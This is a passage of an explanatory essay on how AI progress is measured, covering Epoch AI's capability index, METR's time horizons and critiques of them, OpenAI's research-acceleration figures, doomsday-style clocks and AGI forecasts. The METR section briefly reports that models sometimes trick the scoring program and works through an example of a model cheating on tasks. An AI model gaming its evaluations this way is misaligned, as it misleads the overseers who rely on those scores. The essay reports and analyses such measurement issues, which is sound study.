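The same ten points raise a model's score far less when a benchmark is nearly saturated. By the formula, a model at ECI 160 should get about 96% on ARC-AGI and a model at 170 about 99%. At the current pace, the frontier gains ten points in eight to nine months. By Epoch AI's rough conversion, five points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon when the index launched, so ten points would have meant a fourfold increase.

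Small gaps between the top models mean very little. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all lie within 1.5 points of each other on the Epoch AI page, but each of their intervals is about six points wide, so a headline that ranked the four by ECI would be unreliable. At 14 points a year, 1.5 points is less than six weeks of progress.

### One common factor and what is left over

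A single score makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Researchers have checked this with principal component analysis, a technique for finding a few underlying quantities that reproduce most of the variation in many measurements. Ho and colleagues describe two such analyses. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a few components explained much of the variation in language models' benchmark scores. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI used nearly the same data as the ECI and found that two components explained most of the variation.

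Burnham's first component corresponds roughly to the ECI. He named the second "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models, which tend to be strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. Two models with the same ECI can therefore be good at different things, depending partly on which company made them.

The errors in the ECI's formula follow the same pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves working out where a picture was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that developers specialise. Across benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula accounted for 71% of the variation on average. Ho and colleagues had fitted the formula to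 those same scores, so it may predict new results less accurately.

The common factor is probably weaker than these figures suggest, because the data cover several years. Newer models are better at almost everything, so scores on any two benchmarks will rise together over time even if the underlying skills are barely related. Children's shoe sizes and reading scores are correlated in the same way, because both increase with age. An analysis that pools all the years does not isolate how closely scores are correlated among models of the same age, which is what someone choosing between two models released in the same month needs to know.

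The factor also covers only what the benchmarks test. GPT-5 got zero for long-term memory storage in the ten-domain score, but forgetting cannot lower its ECI if none of the benchmarks test whether a model remembers last week's conversation. Ho and colleagues add that speed and price are missing, and that many benchmarks are unlike real work.

Even among the tested skills, one index value can combine very different results. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini, at medium reasoning effort, with an ECI of 142. The model scored 78% on a mock version of a school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath. A reader who knew only that a model had an ECI of 142 could not say whether it was good at mathematics.

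Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which recover some of the lost detail. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. These values show where a model is unusually strong or weak for its overall level. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the method does not support long-term comparisons between domains, so the values can't show whether AI has improved faster at mathematics than at coding.

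The two indices sometimes rank the leading models differently. *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's AI newsletter, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI but is three points behind it on the Artificial Analysis index. The two publishers use different tests and combine them differently, so both results can be correct, and there may be no single best model.

### Choosing which result to publish

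An index score also depends on which version of a model is tested. On the Artificial Analysis index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 43 at its lowest setting for reasoning effort and 57 at its highest. This 14-point difference is far larger than the gap between rival companies' best models, and the highest setting is slower and more expensive to use. Ho and colleagues kept the best result when their data had several for the same model, so their estimates also lean towards what a model can do under favourable conditions.

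Developers have a reason to report only their best scores. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem and reduces it by running some benchmarks itself and by collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad scores. Epoch AI cannot fully correct for developers who train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. It sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the ECI understates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

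The best-known dispute about selection concerns the vote-based Arena leaderboard. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues reported that the Arena let a few large developers test many private variants of a model and publish only the score they liked best. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many results inflates a score even when no variant is better than the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer tests ten equally good variants and each rating has a typical random error of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average, which gives the developer an advantage over one that tests only a single variant.

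The Arena's operators said that the paper contained factual errors. They also said that they invite all developers to submit models, and that it isn't unfair if one developer chooses to test more variants than another. The second point answers the complaint about unequal access better than the one about accuracy, because if every developer picked its luckiest result, scores across the leaderboard would be too high. Votes cast after a model's release can correct for luck, but not for a developer choosing the variant that voters most enjoy talking to, which may not be the most capable one.

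## Expressing capability as human working time

An ECI score of 150 means little to someone who doesn't follow the index, but most people have a sense of how much work fits into an hour or a day. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, therefore reports capability as a time horizon, expressed in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes for a 50% success rate and reported that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

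### From test results to hours

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page on which the organisation publishes its values, describes the method:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest more than eight hours.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people needed two, three and nine hours, the task would count as 3.8 hours, while the ordinary average would be 4.7. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.
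3. Each AI model makes six separate attempts at every task, in a harness that METR has chosen using a smaller practice set. Reviewers look for attempts in which the model tricked the scoring program, and correct the scores.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, the S-shape behind the ECI, to the results. The curve gives the chance of success at each task length. Length is on a logarithmic scale, so going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from four to eight.
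5. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it passes through 80%.

The fitted curve has this formula:

chance of success = σ(β × log₂(h / t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and σ is the logistic function from the previous section. The term log₂(h / t) counts how many times t must double to reach h. The slope β determines how much the chance of success drops with each doubling of t. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 for the original tasks.

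Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6. To find its 80% horizon, we solve σ(x) = 0.8, which gives x ≈ 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings. Halving four hours 2.3 times divides it by about five, so the 80% horizon is about 48 minutes.

| Time a person needs | Predicted success of a model with a 4-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
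| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 20 hours | 20% |

The success rate falls slowly, so the model still has a one-in-five chance of completing a 20-hour task and fails one in twelve 15-minute tasks. A stricter threshold shortens the horizon drastically, to 71 seconds at 99% success with the same slope. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) used METR's results for the best model of early 2025, whose horizon was one hour at 50% success and about 15 minutes at 80%. That fourfold drop corresponds to a slope of 0.69, which is only slightly steeper but would roughly double the 99% horizon in our example, to nearly two and a half minutes.

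METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, one of the original paper's main authors at METR estimates that measuring them would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length. Those tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If scoring mistakes made 2% of them impossible, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

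The 80% horizon can fall even when a new model does better on very long tasks and no worse on short ones. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, h and β, so it cannot fit the short and long tasks separately. Better results on the long tasks make the whole curve flatter, which can move its 80% point to shorter tasks.

### Common misreadings

The hours in a time horizon measure how long a person would need to do a task, not how long the model can work alone. AI agents (models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps) are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Long stretches of repetitive work don't count as long tasks. METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one.

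A model can also succeed consistently on some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at the time as about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon doesn't show which tasks are in each group, so it can't be used to identify the ones GPT-5 does reliably.

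The figure applies mainly to software and research tasks. The January note reports similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. A model with a four-hour horizon on software tasks would have a horizon of two to six minutes on these tasks. The note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In the other direction, Ho cites Tamay Besiroglu's estimate that computers of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days in chess, though they could not do general office work. That estimate rests on a speculative conversion from chess ratings to hours.

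A time horizon makes no sense for some collections of tasks. OpenAI found that on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, a job's price was unrelated to a model's chance of completing it. Price should be a fair proxy for working time, and the METR note says its author still doesn't know why price and success were unrelated.

An AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of someone's job. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project, and someone who knows the project would be faster. Most jobs also involve other people and results that a program can't score. Ho gives the example that language models write plausible emails in seconds, but answering a message about a project requires knowing what the two people discussed last week and what the sender wants.

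Doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that AI can take over. Some tasks are worth handing over only if the success rate is above 98%, and the failures that remain may also be harder to fix. To convert a horizon into a gain in research speed, METR would need to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking the output. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses that separate question for one company.

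Very long horizons are even harder to interpret. A model with a three-year horizon might be able to do a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or with no feedback. In January, METR had no tasks that involved a conversation with a person, so it could not distinguish between the two from its data.

### How precise the hours are

In late 2025 METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note's author says he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Earlier intervals usually ran from about half the estimate to about twice it. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but he still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

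The intervals grew because the tasks became too easy for the models. METR can locate a horizon only if the model fails often enough on longer tasks. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks and the suite has almost nothing longer. Its 50% horizon is 20 hours if the slope is 0.6, 27 hours if it is 0.5, and 44 hours if it is 0.4. METR has to determine the slope from the few longer tasks.

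In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein, who called the measurement "extremely noisy", and concludes that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, doesn't take the estimate literally either in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But it persuaded her that her January forecast of a best horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year was much too conservative. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

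The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and called the result Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, some of which had confusing instructions or faulty scoring. The table compares the estimates for five models.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Interval, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
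| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | 32–106 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | 74–201 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | 117–480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | 170–729 min |

Each model's old and new estimates are mostly compatible, given the width of the intervals. The change is easier to see when comparing models. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long as GPT-4's on the original tasks and 61 times as long on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things.

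METR changed its testing software at the same time. On the original tasks, o3's estimate fell from 94 to 78 minutes with the new software, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Random variation between runs may explain part of these changes, but METR found that o3 did significantly better with the old software.

About five weeks later, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, which keeps the fitted curve from taking extreme shapes when data are scarce. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's March 2026 note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The values in the table predate this correction. A 20% error is small compared with the intervals, but it could change the order of two closely matched models.

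How METR scores attempts in which the model cheated can have a far larger effect. Counting these attempts as successes rather than failures raises the curve. Neither choice is obviously right, because a model that exploits a flaw in the scoring program might or might not have been able to do the task honestly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model completes half of all 12-hour tasks honestly and cheats on another 30%. If METR counts the cheating as failure, the horizon is 12 hours. If METR counts it as success, the model passes 80% of those tasks, and with a slope of 0.6 its horizon is about 60 hours. If horizons double every four months, that difference equals about nine months of progress, so a chart that plotted only one of the two values would badly mislead readers.

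### The speed of doubling

The January note argues that the slope of the long-run trend matters more than any particular model's horizon. An error that doubles every horizon moves the whole line up without changing its slope. Task lengths in the data also differ by a factor of about 10,000, so it hardly matters for the trend whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

The answer still depends on the starting date and the tasks. This table converts METR's doubling times from January 2026 into growth over one year.

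| Models included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (3.6 times a year) | 196 days (3.6 times a year) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (4.6 times a year) | 131 days (6.9 times a year) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days (10 times a year) | 89 days (17 times a year) |

For the top row METR reused the old estimates of models from before 2023, which partly explains the agreement there. In the other rows the new tasks shorten the doubling time by about a fifth. The starting date affects the doubling time more, which suggests that progress did speed up. However, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and estimated the rest. Tom Cunningham, also at METR, has pointed out that if those estimates are systematically too long or too short, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

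A doubling time can be used to estimate when AI will reach a given time horizon, but the estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. The original paper extrapolated the trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and projected that AI would reach it in 2030. From Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026, AI needs 3.8 more doublings to get there, which would take until spring 2028 at seven months each. The estimate is more uncertain if the doubling time itself shrinks, as it eventually should if AGI would have no limit on task length. The January note cites a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which changing one assumption about how the doubling time shrinks moves the arrival of a fully automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

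### METR's November 2026 update

METR has since built a second task suite, TH2, with tasks that should take people far longer. The 16-hour warning applied to the previous suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results and another measure, MCI. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. It gives the doubling time on the earlier chart as four months, or eightfold growth in a year. At that rate, the time horizon would grow from 12 hours to a working month by spring 2027, a year earlier than with the seven-month trend.

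The title of their post also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Adding longer tasks lets METR measure longer horizons, but timing people on tasks that take weeks is expensive, so the longest horizons depend increasingly on estimates of how long a person would need.

The update also includes tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but according to Newsroom America, its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

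These results matter because developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Success is easiest to reward when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Choosing a good research direction is much harder to reward, since the outcome may take months to become clear. The January note makes a related point about METR's own suite. Any task that a program can grade could also serve as a training exercise, so developers have probably trained their models on something similar. A horizon based on such tasks will tend to overstate what the models can do on other kinds of work.

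The evaluation-design test would be hard to include in the headline figure. Fitting a logistic curve requires successes at some task lengths, so no horizon can be measured for a kind of work in which models never succeed. If METR mixed a few such tasks into a large suite of coding problems, the average would fall slightly, but readers could not tell from it that models had failed all of those tasks.

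### Unrealistic tasks and a small sample of people

In *Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, Nathan Witkin argues that the time horizon is too flawed to support any conclusion. METR did not comment before publication, but its papers and notes address several of his objections.

Witkin first objects to the tasks because a program scores them, they involve no other agents, and a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt. METR rated its tasks on 16 factors that make real work messy, such as a changing environment. No model in the original data succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half, and Witkin thinks METR should have made that its main result. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real work and says that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. These differences are a good reason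 to distrust the hours as a description of ordinary work, but they don't show that the improvement on METR's tasks is illusory.

Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. Most of the original tasks longer than a minute came from a collection called HCAST, in which about a third of the tasks have public solutions. He could identify 35 of the task families that METR used, and 21 of them contained either public solutions or public tasks. Memorised answers would lengthen the measured horizons. They would also exaggerate the speed of progress if newer models had memorised more of them, which is plausible, but Witkin doesn't demonstrate it.

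Witkin's most serious objection concerns the people who set the human times. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks, and the original study used 286 successful attempts at 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. METR paid them by the hour, with bonuses for success and speed. Witkin argues that this rewarded slowness, because only the fastest person on each task won the speed bonus. Ho thinks the pay instead encouraged people to guess quickly and give up early so they could move on to more profitable tasks. Without an experiment on the pay scheme, it is hard to know which effect was larger.

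There is better evidence that the times are too long for experts. On issues from METR's own software projects, the engineers who maintained the code were 5 to 18 times faster than outsiders. METR says on its web page that its times probably overestimate what an expert needs, but argues in the original paper that the trend would hold even if the times were wrong by a factor of ten.

That reply works only if the error is about the same at every task length. Witkin suggests that it grows with length, because expertise saves more time on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose METR's one-minute tasks do take an expert one minute, its eight-hour tasks take an expert only 48 minutes, and the error grows steadily in between. METR would then count 8.9 doublings between the two lengths when there were really 5.6, and a reported doubling time of four months should be 6.4 months. That would be a serious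 correction, but the trend would still be exponential and close to the one METR first reported.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post for which AI wrote nearly all the code, tests part of the objection with METR's data. It treats the human times as uncertain, whereas METR treats them as exact. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. As Witkin says, METR's intervals leave out the uncertainty in human times, but including it widens them by only 14%, far less than he expected.

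ErnestScribbler's reanalysis also counts failed human attempts. METR ignores them, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Including them raises models' time horizons by 28% to 47%, so at least one of METR's choices makes models look less capable. Stronger people may have worked on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not rule this out and has asked METR for the data needed to check.

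Witkin is therefore right about the time estimates, which could easily be several times too long for someone who knows the work. But he goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the chart, because its estimate of the speed of progress is much more reliable.

### Results from inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam compares the benchmark with how AI agents perform on AI companies' own work. He finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Google has published data for only one period, with the release of Gemini 4 Argon, so the comparison over time relies on OpenAI's data.

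Naam extrapolates the benchmark estimates from models' ECI scores, counting every five points as a doubling of the 80% horizon. This gives about nine hours for OpenAI. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. With that measured value, the gap at OpenAI is fifteenfold, but this probably understates it because OpenAI's staff were using newer models in October.

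Part of the gap may arise because OpenAI and METR measure different people's working time. If OpenAI's hours are for researchers who know the project, they should be much lower than METR's for the same task. If experts are 5 to 18 times faster, as in METR's own test, a 33-fold gap would shrink to between two- and sevenfold. Naam acknowledges this difference but says it can't explain the whole gap. He has also raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, so the gap would be wider without that adjustment.

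OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), allows a rough check. For two bands of estimated human time, it gives the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own. The last two rows of the table apply METR's formula to those shares, treating tasks in the two bands as taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
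| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Two bands provide little data for fitting a curve, and the 80% values assume that the curve continues unchanged down to tasks of a few minutes. The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, slower than the four-month doubling on METR's chart but still fast, while the implied 80% horizon hardly moved. Naam emphasises the 80% level when he argues that real-world progress is much slower than the forecasts, but someone who chose 50% could use the same data to argue that it is only a little slower.

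The success rates for different kinds of work suggest why the 80% horizon lags. Agents succeeded on 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (the systems that run finished models for users). *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and test models. With METR's average slope, we would expect success to drop from 79% to 25% if a task became 16 times longer. Monitoring tasks may be shorter, which could explain some of the difference. But if agents fail at some kinds of work regardless of length, the overall success rate can stay below 80% even on quite short tasks.

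TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives rates for broader categories from the same report, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure. A company deciding which work to give to AI agents would learn more from these rates than from any single time horizon.

OpenAI's figures are harder to compare over time than METR's, because METR gives every model the same tasks, while OpenAI's researchers decide each month what to give their agents. OpenAI warns that these choices may have changed as the models improved. The success rates would understate progress if researchers began to hand over harder work, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks at which agents fail.

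Epoch AI has also tested models on tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

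## Clocks and forecast dates set by judgement

METR calculates a time horizon from test results, and anyone with the same data can repeat the calculation. A clock setting or a forecast date depends much more on people's judgement of the evidence. That judgement can cover things that benchmarks don't test, such as new laws and military uses. To decide how far to trust it, readers need to know who decides, what rule they follow, and what would make them move the clock hand or the date back.

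### The Doomsday Clock

According to Mint's *What is the Doomsday clock?* (2026), Eugene Rabinowitch, a physicist who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, set the Doomsday Clock alone for its first quarter-century. After he died in 1973, the *Bulletin*'s leaders took over. Since 2008, its Science and Security Board, a panel of experts on nuclear technology, climate and global security, has set the clock in consultation with a board of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. The panel gives written reasons for each setting, but no formula connects those reasons to the number of seconds to midnight.

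The clock started at seven minutes to midnight in 1947 and reached two minutes in 1953. The Telegraph India's *Ticking Closer Towards Apocalypse* recounts that the *Bulletin* moved it back in the 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union showed signs of cooperation. In 1991, after the two countries signed a major arms treaty, the *Bulletin* moved it back to a record 17 minutes. It has moved back only once since, in 2010. The clock stood at 89 seconds to midnight in 2025 and has stood at 85 since January 2026, a figure that *85 Seconds to Disaster* (Angus, 2026) still gave on 29 November. Mint reports that moving it back would require cooperation on arms control, serious action on climate change, and global safeguards for AI and other new technologies.

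Doomsday Clock settings from different decades are hard to compare. Rogers (2026) notes in *Doomsday Clock 2026* that the *Bulletin* measured only nuclear threats until 2007, when it added climate change. The current setting also covers biological threats and AI, so it doesn't show that nuclear war is more likely now than in 1953. The clock also misses short emergencies because the *Bulletin* reviews it only about once a year. It stood at seven minutes to midnight during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which was over in two weeks.

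AI's contribution to the Doomsday Clock's latest move is unknown, because the four-second change covers every danger together. Live Science's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks 4 seconds closer to midnight* (2026) reports that the panel's two main concerns about AI are its power to amplify disinformation and its spread through countries' defence sectors. The seconds also have no fixed meaning. When the clock moved by one second in 2025, the *Bulletin* explained that even a single second should count as a sign of extreme danger, as quoted in The Independent's *Doomsday clock time*.

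Critics have called the clock a stunt and compared the *Bulletin* to the boy who cried wolf. Rogers reports a more specific complaint from Michael Mann, a climate scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, that the clock combines risks that differ in kind and unfold over different periods. Mann still defends it as a yearly reminder of how precarious our situation is. The *Bulletin* says it wants to start conversations and does not claim to measure existential threats definitively.

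By that standard the clock has had some success. Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, cited it in a speech at the 2021 United Nations climate conference. His speech shows that a politician found the image useful, but not that it changed anyone's policy. The accusation of crying wolf is also hard to test, because we would see no catastrophe whether the warnings had prevented one or there had never been much danger.

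### IMD's AI Safety Clock

IMD weighs regulation and three dimensions of AI, which it calls sophistication, autonomy and execution. Execution includes acting through infrastructure, social networks and weapons. Regulation includes both laws and AI companies' own safety policies.

IMD says its dashboard follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and that its staff add their own research and expert opinions. The dashboard is proprietary. In its table of the clock's first year, IMD (2025) describes each dimension in phrases such as "Early signs of agents", without scores or weights, so an outsider who had read all the same news could not work out the clock's setting.

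| Date of setting | Minutes to midnight | Average pace since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | – |
| December 2024 | 26 | 1 minute a month |
| February 2025 | 24 | 1 minute a month |
| September 2025 | 20 | 0.6 minutes a month |
| March 2026 | 18 | 0.3 minutes a month |

The clock still stood at 18 minutes in early September 2026. IMD presented the September 2025 move as the largest yet, and the total of nine minutes over the year as evidence that risk was growing faster. However, that move covered almost seven months, so the hand had slowed down. The hand's pace depends on when IMD reviews the clock and how far the team decides to move it, so it is a poor measure of the speed of AI progress.

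The distance to midnight is just as ambiguous. In *I Launched the AI Safety Clock*, Wade described 29 minutes as "about halfway there", which makes sense if the whole scale is an hour. On that scale, 18 minutes to midnight is 70% of the way. But IMD also writes the setting as 23:42, and someone who pictures a 24-hour scale would conclude that 99% of the time has gone. Someone who knows the Doomsday Clock could make the opposite mistake and think 18 minutes is safe, because the safest setting in that clock's history was 17 minutes.

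IMD has never moved its clock back. In March 2026, it named some developments that could decide the next move, including AI agents that run continuously across organisations with little oversight, and frontier models that plan far ahead or coordinate with other AI systems. It has been less specific about what would reverse the clock. Wade says effective regulation could, but IMD moved the clock forward in March even though the European Union had begun enforcing its AI Act in the preceding months. If IMD stated in advance which laws or safeguards would move the clock back a minute, readers could check whether it followed its own rule.

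### What each date forecasts

An advantage of forecast dates over clock settings is that people can eventually check whether the event happened on time, if the forecaster defined it clearly. Three of the best-known sources of AI forecast dates define very different events.

Anyone with a Metaculus account can enter a range of possible dates with a probability for each. The site combines the entries, giving more weight to recent ones, and displays the median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. For its "weakly general AI" question, somebody must publicly announce a single system that can do all of the following:

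- pass a text-only Turing test of the kind required for the Loebner Prize's silver medal;
- score at least 90% on a test of common sense such as WinoGrande;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

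The criteria for the harder question, about the "first general AI system", include a longer Turing test with images and sound, and a robot that can assemble a model car.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys a fixed panel of experts, along with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Respondents forecast when most panellists would agree that such AI exists. The median expert put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80% and, assuming it does, gave 2050 as the median year. Together, these answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so it would be wrong to report 2050 as the year by which experts give AGI even odds.

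The AI Futures Project combines a computer model with its authors' judgement. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focused on a Superhuman AI Researcher, the stage at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

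| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Median | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | None | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | None | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| FRI experts | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | 2050 | April–May 2026 |
| FRI superforecasters | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | 2047 | April–May 2026 |
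| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Development as fast as technically feasible | November 2027 | August 2026 |
| Halstead | Automated Coder | Development as fast as technically feasible | January 2029 | August 2026 |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | Development as fast as technically feasible | January 2030 | August 2026 |
| All AI Futures authors | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 | November 2026 |

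The medians leave out most of the uncertainty. Lifland's August forecast gives a 10% chance that an Automated Coder arrives by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it arrives after October 2070.

The conditions also affect how people can check these forecasts. If companies deliberately slow down and no Superhuman AI Researcher appears in 2027, the AI Futures forecast won't have failed. Its milestones depend on what a company would prefer, which outsiders may find hard to determine.

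### A wait that grew from 20 to 25 months

In August 2025, the Metaculus median date for weakly general AI was April 2027, about 20 months away. By July 2026, the median had moved to August 2028, so the forecast wait had grown to about 25 months even though almost a year had passed.

The highest ECI score rose from 150 to about 162 over the same period, so AI had not become less capable. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures it examined.

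Some of the increase could come from the passage of time alone. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that an event will happen in the next 20 months, spread evenly, and spreads the other 50% over the following 80 months. The median wait is 20 months. Eleven months later, the event has not happened:

1. Nine of the first 20 months remain, so 22.5 points of the original probability are left there.
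2. With the 50 points for the later period, 72.5 points are left in total, and the new median is where half of them, 36.25, have been used up.
3. The next nine months use up 22.5 points. The other 13.75 take another 22 months, at 0.625 points a month.

The median wait is now 31 months, although the forecaster has learned only that the event didn't happen early. A wait can therefore grow from 20 to 25 months even if AI is progressing steadily.

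Forecasters also had reasons to move their dates later in 2025. Wiblin (2026) explains in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that reasoning models trained on mathematics and code mostly did not improve at messier tasks, such as booking a flight, though many had hoped they would. Much of the models' improvement also came from longer thinking time, which was too expensive to keep increasing at the same rate. During 2025 the median for the harder Metaculus question moved from July 2031 to November 2033.

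But that pessimism cannot easily explain the change in 2026. By July the harder question's date had moved closer again, to October 2032, while the easier one's had moved further away. The wording of the easier question is a more likely explanation. Developers train models on text from the web, which probably includes more than ten SAT exams, and making a model more capable doesn't remove them from its training data. The Loebner Prize last took place in 2019, so someone else would have to organise a comparable Turing test. The forecasts may depend more on when somebody will run the required tests, or how strictly Metaculus will apply its conditions, than on when AI will have the abilities.

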